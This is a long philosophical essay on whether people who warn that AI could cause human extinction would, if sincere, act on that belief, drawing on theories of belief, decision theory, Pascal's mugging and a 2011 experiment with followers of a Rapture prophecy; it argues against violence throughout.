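# Do beliefs about imminent catastrophe predict what people do?

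## What does the argument "if you believed that, you would act" claim?

People who say that a catastrophe is coming often hear that they would act differently if they believed it. The writer John Lanchester once wondered something similar about climate activists, and the same thought came up in September 2026 in the public quarrel over artificial intelligence (AI). On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation on the social network X (Huamani 2026, Associated Press). His message drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

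The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, describes how readers reacted to that line. Some attributed it to a campaign for regulation, self-promotion or a wish to raise share prices. Others thought nobody could hold such a belief, because anyone who did would "be bombing datacenters instead of posting on Twitter". Goedecke names none of these readers, and it is unclear from his essay how many there were, but the reasoning is easy to find elsewhere. In a Hacker News forum thread about an essay titled *The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence*, one user wrote that anyone who really believed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI since at least 2008, "would be taking direct action against a clear and present danger".

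The suspicion about share prices is a separate argument, about motive. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, and Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argue that talk of catastrophe helps sell AI, because a machine that could end the world sounds worth paying for. Evidence about who gains is relevant to that argument. Coxon told Axios (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left the company two months before his shares would have vested, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* points out that experts with no tie to the big companies are just as worried. Neither fact answers the remark about bombs, which is about what the believers do and would apply even if none of them made money from AI.

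People can use "if you believed that, you would act" to argue for at least three different conclusions: that those who warn of imminent catastrophe do not believe what they say, that they ought to start bombing, or that their warnings are false or better left unsaid.

### The sincerity version

1. Anyone who believed that AI may soon kill everyone would attack data centres.
2. Coxon and his colleagues do not attack data centres.
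3. So they do not believe that AI may soon kill everyone.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so whether the argument succeeds depends on whether they are true, mostly the first. To refute the first premise, one needs people whose belief nobody doubts but who did not act as it predicts. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, gives the example of people in 1945 who thought that nuclear weapons would eventually be used if every country got them. They feared that their families would burn, but they did not go after the owners of uranium mines to prove it. Another user in the Hacker News thread proposed the same kind of test by asking whether the reasoning also applies to people who think that accidents in gain-of-function research (laboratory work that gives viruses new abilities) endanger millions.

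An arguer can weaken the claim from "anyone who believed that would act" to "most believers would act" or "believers act more often than other people". Inaction then still makes sincerity less likely, but how much less depends on how many real believers would attack something. If hardly any would, Coxon's inaction is very weak evidence of insincerity.

He can also replace the attack with a milder act, such as quitting, protesting or giving up money. This makes the first premise much more plausible but weakens the second, since some of the people in question, including Coxon, have done these things.

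Even a sound argument of this kind would not show that anybody lied. The philosopher Neil Levy, writing about people who report odd beliefs, such as that the Earth is flat, distinguishes insincere reports from cases in which people mistake something they imagine for something they believe. People who make this mistake are honest but wrong about what they believe. "You don't really believe that" can mean that someone is insincere or that they are mistaken in this way, and different evidence would bear on each claim.

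### The duty version

Here the arguer grants the belief and draws a demand from it.

1. You believe that AI will kill everyone unless somebody stops it.
2. Attacking data centres would stop it, or at least make it less likely.
3. Whoever believes that everyone is about to die ought to do whatever makes that less likely, however wrong the act would otherwise be.
4. So you ought to attack data centres.

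In conversation, people tend to state the first premise and the conclusion but leave out the second premise, which is where the argument can be challenged. Yudkowsky rejects that premise. He compares the attacker to a parent who kills puppies because his child has cancer. Whether the parent is 10% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis makes no difference, since killing puppies does not cure cancer. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that violence could make things worse. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 98% still has a great deal to lose if an attack raises it to 99%. Confidence in the first premise, however high, therefore does not establish the second.

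The third premise needs a separate answer. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* notes that some people responded to Yudkowsky by asking whether terrorism would be worth it if it did work. Saying that it would not work does not answer that question. A person can reject the third premise without any view on whether attacks would succeed if they accept a moral constraint, meaning a rule against certain acts that holds even when breaking it would have better results.

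The same belief yields an opposite duty if the second premise is different. Goedecke reports that many AI researchers expect somebody to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) whatever they themselves do. He writes that, on that assumption, one might be obliged to try to build it first.

A critic cannot consistently make both the duty version and the sincerity version of the argument against the same person, because the duty version assumes that the person holds the belief and the sincerity version denies it. A reply to one version does not answer the other either. Proof that sincere believers almost never attack anything would refute the sincerity version but not the duty version, because people often neglect their duties.

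### The consequences version

1. If AI really is about to kill everyone, attacks on data centres are justified.
2. Attacks on data centres are not justified.
3. So AI is not about to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky calls this an appeal to consequences, the fallacy of treating a claim as false because believing it would have bad results. He jokes that, on this reasoning, the laws of physics would have to check whether somebody might use each possible event to argue for violence. His criticism is fair against someone who points only to the harm the belief does, because a true claim can have terrible effects on the people who hear it.

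Set out as above, however, the argument is valid, and I think the fault lies in holding both premises together.

Anyone who thinks no fact about AI could justify such attacks must reject the first premise. If they think a great enough danger could justify the attacks, they cannot assert the second premise until they know whether the danger is real, which is the point in dispute. In both cases, they have to examine AI itself to find out what it will do.

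Some people conclude instead that nobody should voice the belief in public, whether or not it is true. This argument is not fallacious, but it needs other premises: that the warning will move some people to violence, and that this harm outweighs the good the warning does. Evidence that warnings rarely lead to attacks would count against it, as would evidence that the danger is real, because silence would then do more harm. Yudkowsky accepts that the leaders of a movement should ask their followers to stay peaceful, but not that speech about important matters should depend on how a madman might interpret it.

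A critic can object to what believers propose without doubting their sincerity. A reader of the newsletter Human Progress grants that many of them are sincere, but replies that "sincerity is not a moral defense" and condemns Yudkowsky's proposal that nations be willing to bomb data centres. Yudkowsky wants states to enforce a treaty, with an airstrike as the last resort, and he opposes attacks by private persons. An argument that starts with one of these acts and ends with the other has changed the subject.

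### Three meanings of "would"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "would", which can express a prediction, a requirement of reason or a moral obligation. Suppose a man knows that his tyres are worn smooth. We may predict that he will replace them, because most people in his position do. We may say that reason requires him to replace them. He wants to arrive alive, can afford new tyres and thinks they would help, so driving on the old ones is inconsistent with his other beliefs and desires. Or we may say that he owes it to the children he drives to school.

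These links can hold or fail separately. The man may put off going to the garage for months, as people do. The prediction has then failed, but the requirement and the obligation still hold. If he plans to scrap the car tomorrow and doesn't drive it before then, he is not rationally or morally required to buy new tyres, although his belief hasn't changed.

The sincerity version needs the prediction that a believer would act. Showing that a believer would be inconsistent not to act is not enough, because few people are consistent about everything. The duty version needs the claim that a believer is morally obliged to act. Inconsistency alone supports neither conclusion, since a person can resolve the inconsistency by acting, by dropping the belief, or by changing his mind about what he wants or what would work.

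### What the believer believes

Believing a claim means taking it to be true, with or without certainty. A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to a claim. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI researchers use "p(doom)" to mean a person's credence that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, cited in Astral Codex Ten, over half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

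People use these terms loosely. Nathan Lambert complains in his newsletter Interconnects that people who talk about existential risks mean very different things by them. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to discuss, but that lesser disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, are worth debating. Published figures also refer to different things, as shown by those in Axios, Astral Codex Ten and Wennerberg (2026), *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*.

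| Who | Probability | Of what | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | within a decade | Axios |
| Buck Shlegeris, AI safety researcher | about 20% | death, enslavement or collateral damage that ends normal life | within a year | Wennerberg |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | things going "really, really badly" | no period given | Axios |
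| Paul Christiano, former head of alignment at OpenAI | 50% | "doom" | shortly after AI reaches human level | Astral Codex Ten |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI researcher | about 80% | AI killing everyone | no period given | Astral Codex Ten |

Hubinger's 10%, spread evenly over ten years, is about 1% a year, while Shlegeris's 20% is for a single year and covers a wider set of outcomes. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* also criticizes percentages for making guesswork look like mathematics. If so, even two people who give the same number may agree on little.

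People say that everyone in the table "believes in catastrophe", and they say the same of someone who puts the chance at 99%. But a researcher who puts the chance at 10% thinks that AI probably will not kill everyone. Coxon's word was "could". She has good reason to pay into a pension, because there is a nine-in-ten chance that she will need it, whereas someone at 99% who did the same would have to explain why. If she attacked a data centre, there would be a nine-in-ten chance that she was hurting people over a catastrophe that was never going to happen.

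Inside a lab, according to Axios, a 10% risk of catastrophe can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, but the public may hear it differently, since almost nobody would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. This difference may explain part of the disbelief in September, because readers heard an emergency and expected the researchers to act accordingly. The tone of the warning cannot have helped. Wennerberg, who thinks the researchers are sincere, complains that Hubinger reported possible human extinction as though it were a fun piece of trivia.

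It also matters whether the believer expects the catastrophe on a particular date. Someone who is sure that the world will end on a certain Friday has no use for money after that day and can't put things off, and by Saturday everyone will know whether he was right. Coxon gave no date. He told CNN, in remarks quoted in IBTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, that there is no risk of extinction "right now" because current models are not intelligent enough. He fears later systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. Someone who believes this can expect to owe rent next month, and there is no particular day when it becomes absurd to go to work as usual.

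An open-ended danger is also hard to test. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) likens talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. Valentine proposes that people who focus on doom should seriously reconsider if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in mid-2025. Valentine admits to having no precise definition of "basically", so a believer who wanted to carry on past 2028 could argue that the situation had changed.

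## Does a belief alone imply any action?

An old theory of belief supports the prediction that a real believer would act. In 1859 the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain argued that to believe something is to be ready to act on it. Someone who believes that the ice will hold, for example, is prepared to walk across it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took up the idea in the 1870s. He later founded pragmatism, which he called little more than a corollary of Bain's definition. Peirce considered a belief a kind of habit, a rule for action. He also wrote that a belief prepares us to behave in a certain way when the occasion arises, rather than making us act at once. A person may therefore hold a belief for years before having an occasion to act on it.

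The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists the dispositions that philosophers in this tradition usually have in mind. Someone who believes a claim tends to agree with it when asked (if she is candid), to be surprised if it proves false, to accept what follows from it, and to rely on it in making plans. Coxon could have had all of these dispositions while working at Anthropic. A critic who judges his belief only by whether he attacks data centres has to explain why that one possible sign of belief should count for more than the others.

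### Measuring belief by what people would stake on it

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey used the link between belief and action to measure how strongly people believe things. His 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" starts from the old method of offering bets. If a woman would pay at most 80p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, her credence in rain is 0.8. Ramsey thought this method fundamentally sound but inexact, because a pound means less to a rich woman than to a poor one, and some people enjoy or dislike gambling for its own sake. He replaced money with the value that the person puts on each outcome. He also treated ordinary conduct as a kind of betting, so that someone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run.

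In one of his examples, a walker at a crossroads thinks he knows the right road but isn't sure. He sees somebody half a mile away across the fields and could go over to ask. Let r be the value to the walker of taking the right road, w the value of taking the wrong one, f the trouble of crossing the fields, and p his credence that he is already right. If he asks, he gets r − f. If he walks on, he can expect pr + (1 − p)w. These are equal when f = (1 − p)(r − w), so if f is the most trouble he would take to ask, his credence is p = 1 − f/(r − w). For example, if the right road is worth 100 units more to him than the wrong one, and he would take at most 20 units of trouble to ask, his credence is 0.8.

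Suppose another walker would put up with only 5. He may be more confident, with a credence of 0.95. But he may also have a credence of 0.8 and care less about where he ends up, so that the right road is worth only 25 more to him than the wrong one. Someone who watches both men from a distance can't tell. Ramsey's method reads a credence off a person's conduct only when we already know what that person wants and what the alternatives would cost him. (Bets on human extinction have a further defect, since nobody who wins one can collect.)

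Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, points out that Ramsey was looking for credence, or degree of belief, as a causal component of action. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey later replaced this psychological reading with one on which credences express a condition of consistency, on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility (the average of how good the possible outcomes are for someone, weighted by their probabilities). Credences help to predict what believers will do if they are causes of action, but on the later reading they help us judge whether a person's choices fit together.

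### Why the same belief can lead to opposite acts

In the mid-twentieth century, some philosophers, the analytical behaviourists, hoped to go further than Bain and define belief entirely in terms of outward behaviour. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both published the standard objection in 1957. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a man who believes that it will rain. He will take an umbrella only if he also believes that umbrellas keep off water and doesn't want to get wet. If he likes getting wet, he will leave it at home, even though his belief about the weather is the same.

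The behaviourist can add these conditions to the definition and say that a man believes it will rain if he would take an umbrella, provided that he wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas work. But the definition was supposed to eliminate words like "wants" and "believes". Some later philosophers tried to solve this problem by defining beliefs and desires together, through the joint part they play in producing behaviour. This may rescue a theory of the mind, but it does not let anyone infer an act from a single belief, because a belief leads to action only in combination with desires and other beliefs.

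Two people with the same belief can rationally do opposite things if they want different things. Suppose two sisters are convinced that a nuclear war is likely within the year. One moves to a remote island because she wants to survive. The other moves back to the capital, where their parents live, because she wants to be with them at the end. A neighbour who assumed that everyone wants above all to survive would wrongly conclude that the second sister did not expect a war.

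Some beliefs hardly show in behaviour at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions someone recently paralysed, a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges wrong but keeps quiet about it, and an American who never travels but believes that there is at least one church in Nice. A defender of the link between belief and action can reply that, like many scientific laws, it holds only when other things are equal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* similarly states that believing a claim "typically" disposes one to act as if it were true. The reply is reasonable, but a critic who relies on it has to show that other things were equal for the person he is accusing.

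Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) contains the best-known account of how belief and desire combine to give someone a reason to act. Davidson argued that a person's reason for doing something consists of a favourable attitude towards acts of a certain kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson added that the reason must also cause the act, since someone can have a good reason to do something but do it for a different reason. A researcher who fears AI might leave her company because of that fear, or because her husband has found work in another city. So even if she did what a critic demands, that would not settle what she believes.

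The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, generalizes the point by holding that no belief moves anyone to act without a separate desire. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. He thought someone could have this preference without being mistaken about the facts. Modern Humeans such as Michael Smith distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. People revise their beliefs to match the world, but try to change the world to match their desires.

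Thomas Nagel and John McDowell reject the Humean theory. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel argued that if a person recognises that she will have a reason to do something tomorrow, that recognition can move her to prepare for it today. We may say she then wants to prepare, but this desire comes from recognising the reason and need not exist beforehand. McDowell argued similarly that seeing what a situation calls for can move a virtuous person to act. Humeans reply that people who are depressed or worn out may still believe they ought to do something while feeling no inclination to do it.

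The beliefs that Nagel thinks can move people by themselves are about what they have reason to do, such as "I ought to prevent this". "AI may kill everyone before 2030" is a forecast. Whichever theory of motivation is right, someone who believes that forecast still needs the other premises of the duty version to conclude "I ought to attack a data centre".

### What "you would do Y" takes for granted

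Call these further premises auxiliary assumptions. When a critic tells a believer "if you believed that, you would do Y", he relies on at least five of them:

1. She cares about the outcome, enough to give something up for it.
2. She thinks that Y would make the catastrophe less likely.
3. She knows of nothing better to do instead.
4. She thinks that Y is permissible.
5. She is able to do Y.

The critic's prediction is that if she believes in the catastrophe and all five assumptions are true, she will do Y. If she doesn't do it, at least one of the six claims is false, but her inaction alone doesn't tell us which. (For the duty version, it matters whether Y really would help and really is permissible. A person's opinion on these points may be wrong.)

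Scientists face the same difficulty when an experiment goes against them, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem emphasised. In the first half of the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as they had calculated from Newton's laws. They kept the laws but gave up the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury was also off course, so they looked for another planet there, but they never found one. Einstein later showed that Newton's theory was at fault. A believer's friends therefore cannot assume that the fault always lies with an auxiliary assumption rather than with the belief.

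The more likely the five assumptions are to hold for a woman, the more her failure to do Y counts against her believing in the catastrophe. Suppose a critic is 90% sure that she believes in it and, independently, 90% sure that all five assumptions hold for her. Suppose also that nobody does Y without the belief. When she fails to do Y, his confidence that she believes should drop to about 47%. If he had been only 10% sure of the assumptions, it should drop from 90% to about 89%. When Y is signing a petition, the assumptions probably hold for most people. When Y is bombing a data centre, the critic has to assume that she expects the bomb to help, thinks it is permissible to plant it, and has the skill to build it. Few people meet all of those conditions, whatever they think about AI.

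### When is an act worth its cost?

Decision theory offers a way to put several of these assumptions into one test. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe if the person does not act, and q the probability if she does. V is the value of averting the catastrophe and C is the cost of the act, both measured on the same scale. If she does nothing, her expected loss is pV. If she acts, it is qV + C. Acting is better when

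(p − q)V > C.

The condition includes p only as part of the difference p − q, which is the act's marginal effect. In the following cases, V is 1,000 and C is 5.

| Case | p | q | Gain, (p − q)V | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain of doom, act makes no difference | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | −5 |
| Mildly worried, act helps a little | 0.05 | 0.04 | 10 | 5 |
| Mildly worried, act backfires | 0.05 | 0.06 | −10 | −15 |

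The man who is 99% sure of disaster has no reason to act, however large V is, because nothing he does would reduce the risk. The woman who puts the danger at only 5% has a good reason to act. With these values, an act is worth doing if it lowers the risk by more than half a percentage point. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from their behaviour that she is more convinced of the danger than he is.

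In the last row, the act raises the risk. For example, a violent protest might make the public distrust everyone who asks for regulation. Each extra percentage point of risk does the same harm however high the risk was to begin with.

The strength of a belief can still matter, for two reasons. First, no act can remove more risk than there is. With the same V and C, a person who puts the danger at 0.4% can gain at most 4, even from an act that removes it completely. That is less than C, so she should not act. Second, some acts remove a fixed share of a risk, whatever its size. If an act would cut the danger by a tenth, the man at 99% gains 99 and the woman at 5% gains 5, which just covers C. The critic's expectation is sensible for acts of this sort. People who think a flood very likely have more reason to buy sandbags than people who think it unlikely, because the sandbags work about equally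 well for everyone.

Whether stopping one AI company is like buying sandbags depends on why the believer is pessimistic. Suppose five companies are building a dangerous machine, and each independently has an 80% chance of causing the catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. Closing one company lowers it to 99.84%, a gain of only 1.3 when V is 1,000. If each company instead has a 1% chance, the total risk is 4.9%, and closing one lowers it to 3.9%, a gain of 9.6. Real companies aren't independent, and closing one might frighten the rest or free up its staff to join them. But the example shows how someone who thinks the disaster has many possible causes, each sufficient by itself, can feel both very pessimistic and helpless, because removing one cause would reduce the risk very little.

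An act can pass the test and still not be the right choice. Suppose a march has benefits of 10 and drawbacks of 5, for a net benefit of 5, while a letter to a legislator has benefits of 7 and drawbacks of 1, for a net benefit of 6. If she has time for only one, she should write the letter. Someone who accepts a moral constraint applies the test only to acts that the constraint allows.

### Do vast stakes demand action anyway?

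A critic might object that 1,000 is far too small a number for the end of humanity. If V is large enough, even a minute marginal effect produces a huge gain. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, quotes such a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If humanity survives, perhaps ten quadrillion people (10¹⁶) could still live on Earth. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth a hundred million lives (10⁸) in expectation. The rule above would therefore permit the loss of any smaller number of lives in return for a change in the risk that no one could detect.

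This is the best argument for thinking that belief in a danger of extinction commits people to extreme acts. It doesn't require a strong belief, because someone with a p(doom) of 1% could have the same marginal effect as someone with 99%, and both would have to do the same things under the rule. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept such reasoning, and much of their dispute is about a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging.

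In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and asks a fictional Blaise Pascal for his wallet. In exchange, he offers to return the next day and use magical powers to give Pascal extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in ten quadrillion. The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him a thousand quadrillion. Pascal can then expect to gain 100 happy days for the one he gives up, and he hands over the wallet because he is committed to maximising expected utility. Bostrom credits the problem's name to Yudkowsky, who described the problem in 2007. In Yudkowsky's version, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people.

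One reply is that Pascal should believe the mugger less as the promises grow. Pascal does this early in the dialogue, when he puts the chance of seeing 100 livres at a thousand to one and the chance of seeing 20,000 far lower. Baumann (2009) remarks in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger does not object to this. If Pascal's credence falls faster than the promised reward rises for every possible offer, the mugger can never make the trade attractive, but it is hard to see why it must always fall that fast.

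Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a version of Pascal's mugging that involves no magic. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague, and that the brewery whose beer he is drinking makes the only vaccine but needs £2 to pay its electricity bill. The descendant puts the chance of the plague at one in a billion, and the chance that his £2 would make the difference at one in a million. Together, these give a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion future lives, or ten lives in expectation. He objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early from something else. But even if the chance of that is 99%, he would still save a tenth of a life in expectation, so he spends the £2 on a pint for the stranger.

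The stranger then tells Pascal that every choice he makes for the rest of his life will be like this one. For example, driving to one shop would take him past an embassy, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the shop's calming blue packaging might equally stop some future leader from making a rash decision, so such possibilities should cancel out. The stranger replies that they need not cancel exactly, and that the smallest difference is enough to decide what Pascal must do. Pascal "might even have to commit murder" if the calculation favoured it.

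Most people take this as proof that something is wrong with the rule. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, thinks rejecting the conclusion is worse than accepting it. Fanaticism, in his sense, is the view that for any guaranteed benefit and any probability, however small, there is a finite prize so great that the small chance of it is better than the guarantee. His example is a choice between giving $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria and giving it to research that has a tiny chance of making endless blissful lives possible in the far future. He admits that his intuition favours the malaria charity.

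Wilkinson distrusts that intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. He cites evidence that jurors were as ready to convict when a fingerprint match had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being false as when it had a one-in-a-million chance. He also cites evidence that many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results suggest that we have little feeling for the difference between small probabilities, but they don't show in which direction we should correct our judgments.

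His other arguments are harder for his opponents to answer. Suppose you are guaranteed some benefit, and are offered a vastly greater one in exchange for a 1% smaller chance of getting it. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After a thousand trades, your chance of getting anything is about one in 23,000, and further trades can make it as small as you like. To avoid this, you must either refuse some trade, which means that at some point no improvement in the prize can make up for a 1% cut in your chances, or say that each trade is an improvement but the whole series is not. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, describes the same three options as recklessness (accepting every trade), timidity (refusing one) and preferences that don't carry over from one step to the next.

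A popular way to avoid fanaticism is to give each additional good less weight the more good there already is, so that the value of any prize has a limit. Wilkinson objects that the right choice today could then depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. If the Egyptians were numerous and happy, the world is closer to the limit, and a gamble on a better future is worth less. He also argues that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer one option to another while knowing that she would reverse that preference if she learned more, whatever she learned.

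Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some of these arguments are problems only for the less plausible alternatives to fanaticism, and that others are equally problems for fanatics. One difficulty for fanatics comes from the St Petersburg game, in which coin tosses determine how many lives a player saves: two with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected number saved, so that number is infinite, although every possible result is finite. A player who maximises expected lives saved would therefore give up any result she got, however good, for the chance to play again.

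Tarsney rejects fanaticism partly because of gambles like this, but he doesn't think rationality requires the opposite view either. He argues that a rational person may weigh small chances of enormous outcomes in a range of ways. If so, a believer can rationally refuse to stake everything on a one-in-a-billion chance of having an effect, and we can't infer anything from her refusal about her belief in the danger.

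Tarsney also shows why ignoring all very small probabilities isn't enough to escape the problem. That policy would dismiss the mugger, whose story is almost certainly false. But suppose a young woman is thinking of becoming a diplomat to prevent nuclear war. The chance of such a war this century may be quite large, though her career would change it only by a tiny amount. A rule for ignoring improbable events doesn't cover a drop from, say, 10% to 9.9999999%. The EA Forum compares work on such dangers with voting, since one ballot hardly ever decides an election, yet few people think voters are the victims of a mugging. The same comparison fits researchers who put the danger from AI at 10% or more. Their belief isn't fanatical, but it may be fanatical to argue that they must do anything at all to reduce that danger by a billionth of a percentage point.

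A rule against tiny differences would cover the diplomat, but Tarsney argues that it leads to circular preferences. Suppose the diplomat always prefers a sure improvement of one unit to a one-in-a-thousand chance of any larger benefit, and the future could go in a thousand equally likely ways. She is offered a deal that makes every possible future one unit better but also makes one of them a thousand units worse. By her rule, she should accept. She then accepts the same deal with the next future, and so on through all thousand. Each future has now gained a thousand units and lost a thousand, so she is back where she began, even though each deal was an improvement by her rule.

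Even a convinced fanatic needs to know whether an act would help or do harm. Suppose that bombing a data centre had three chances in ten billion of preventing extinction and two chances in ten billion of causing it. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, the bombing would save a million lives in expectation. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would lose a million. The high stakes magnify the expected gain or loss, but they don't make it easier to tell which probability is larger, and nobody can estimate the effects of a bombing to within one part in ten billion.

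## What do people do with their money when they expect the world to end?

Financial choices are a fairer test of people's beliefs than whether they carry out a bombing. Turning down a payment that will arrive after they expect the world to end hurts nobody and takes no skill, and almost everyone prefers more money to less. Most of the auxiliary assumptions needed to predict behavior from belief therefore hold for most people.

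### Five dollars before Judgement Day

In 2011, four economists offered such a choice to people who expected the world to end within weeks. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, had announced that the Rapture would come on 21 May. He said God would take the saved to heaven, and everyone else would live through five months of chaos before God destroyed all of creation on 21 October. He reached the May date by counting 7,000 years from Noah's flood, which he dated to 4990 BC, and said there was no longer any question about the date. His network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

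Journalists reported that some followers were emptying their bank accounts or closing their businesses. Such stories are hard to interpret because people may exaggerate their sacrifices, or make real ones to impress other believers. In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) therefore offered followers a private choice that would cost them money if the world did not end.

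On Sunday 8 May and Sunday 15 May, the researchers set up a table outside the hall in Alameda where Camping led a Bible study. On Saturday 14 May, they did the same outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon, but they hold that nobody can know the date. Each participant received $5 in cash. The researchers recruited 29 Adventists and 27 followers of Camping, but excluded four of the followers, which left 23. Two of the four were only observing the group. The other two were a mother and daughter, excluded because the mother had started discussing the experiment with her daughter.

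Each participant then chose between a cheque for another $5 that day and one for some other amount in four weeks, after the predicted date. A sheet showed 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500. The participant circled every amount he would rather have in four weeks than $5 now, and the smallest amount he circled was his cutoff. The researchers tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. In one version it counted if a single coin came up heads (a 50% chance), and in the other only if all four coins did (about 6%). If it counted, they drew a ball. The participant got the amount on the ball in four weeks if it was at least his cutoff, and otherwise he got $5 at once.

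People do best under these rules by stating their true cutoff, because the cutoff they state affects which offers they accept but not how much those offers pay. Suppose a woman would wait only for $10 or more. If she says her cutoff is $50, she may miss a $30 payment that she wanted. If she says it is $6, she may have to wait four weeks for $8 when she would rather have the $5.

Of the 23 followers, 22 preferred $5 that day to any amount on the sheet, including $500. The other had a cutoff of $200. Among the Adventists, the median cutoff was $7 and the average about $20. Whether the choice had a 6% or a 50% chance of counting made no detectable difference in either group.

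These cutoffs can be turned into credences. Let p now stand for the probability that the world goes on, v for the cutoff, and δ for what a dollar in four weeks is worth today to someone who is sure of being there to spend it. A person who finds the two cheques equally attractive satisfies

5 = δpv.

If the typical Adventist was certain the world would still exist in June, his p was 1, and his cutoff of $7 gives δ = 5/7. If the followers were just as impatient, a cutoff of $500 gives p = 5 ÷ (5/7 × 500) = 0.014, so their credence that the world would end was at least 98.6%. It may have been higher, since $500 was the largest amount offered and someone who refused it might have refused $5,000 too. By the same calculation, the follower who would have waited for $200 had a credence of 96.5%.

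The calculation assumes that both groups were equally patient and trusted the researchers equally. A follower who suspected that the later cheque would bounce also had a reason to take the $5. The Adventists gave ordinary answers, so the researchers probably didn't seem untrustworthy in general, but Camping's followers may have been warier of strangers.

The sample was also tiny and self-selected. About half of those who read the consent form declined to continue. Some members of both groups refused because the experiment looked like gambling, or like work on their Sabbath. Augenblick and colleagues think these were the stricter believers. If so, the people who stayed were, if anything, less devout than the rest.

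The stakes were small as well. The choice counted only if the coins came up heads. In that case, someone willing to wait for any amount from $5 upwards would have received $79 on average, and a follower who refused every amount gave up about $74. The expected cost of refusing was therefore about $5 in the 6% version and $37 in the 50% version. A follower with private doubts might pay that much to feel loyal, even with nobody watching. The ethics rules for such research kept the economists from offering sums large enough to rule this out.

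Still, if the followers had professed the prophecy only to fit in, most of them should have given private answers much like the Adventists', but none of their answers were close. These figures come from the 2012 paper, which had not yet been peer reviewed. In the abstract of the journal version, *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) again conclude that the beliefs were extreme and sincere, and that changes in price did not affect them.

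The failed prophecy did not affect them much at first either. Two hours after the Rapture was due to begin, the moderator of an online forum for believers posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the moderator had not allowed for daylight saving time. Members kept proposing new dates until 23 May, when Camping announced that the judgement had taken place spiritually.

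### The Millerites' crops

The Adventists had learned from experience to be cautious about dates. Their church grew out of the movement around William Miller, an American farmer and preacher whose followers expected Christ to return in 1843 and then in 1844. The last date most of them accepted was 22 October 1844.

In popular legend, the Millerites put on white robes that day and climbed hills and roofs to be closer to heaven. Francis Nichol looked for first-hand evidence of the robes for his book *The Midnight Cry* (1944) and found none he considered reliable. Nichol was an Adventist defending the founders of his church, but later historians have mostly agreed with him about the robes.

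The stories about property are better supported. Some farmers left their crops in the fields that autumn, and some shopkeepers closed their shops or gave away their goods. Nobody counted them, and the remembered cases may have been the most striking. The historian Richard Kyle, quoted by Augenblick and colleagues, calls the Millerites "quite sober and unmarked by fanaticism", although people at the time reported that the Millerites were ready to make very costly financial decisions.

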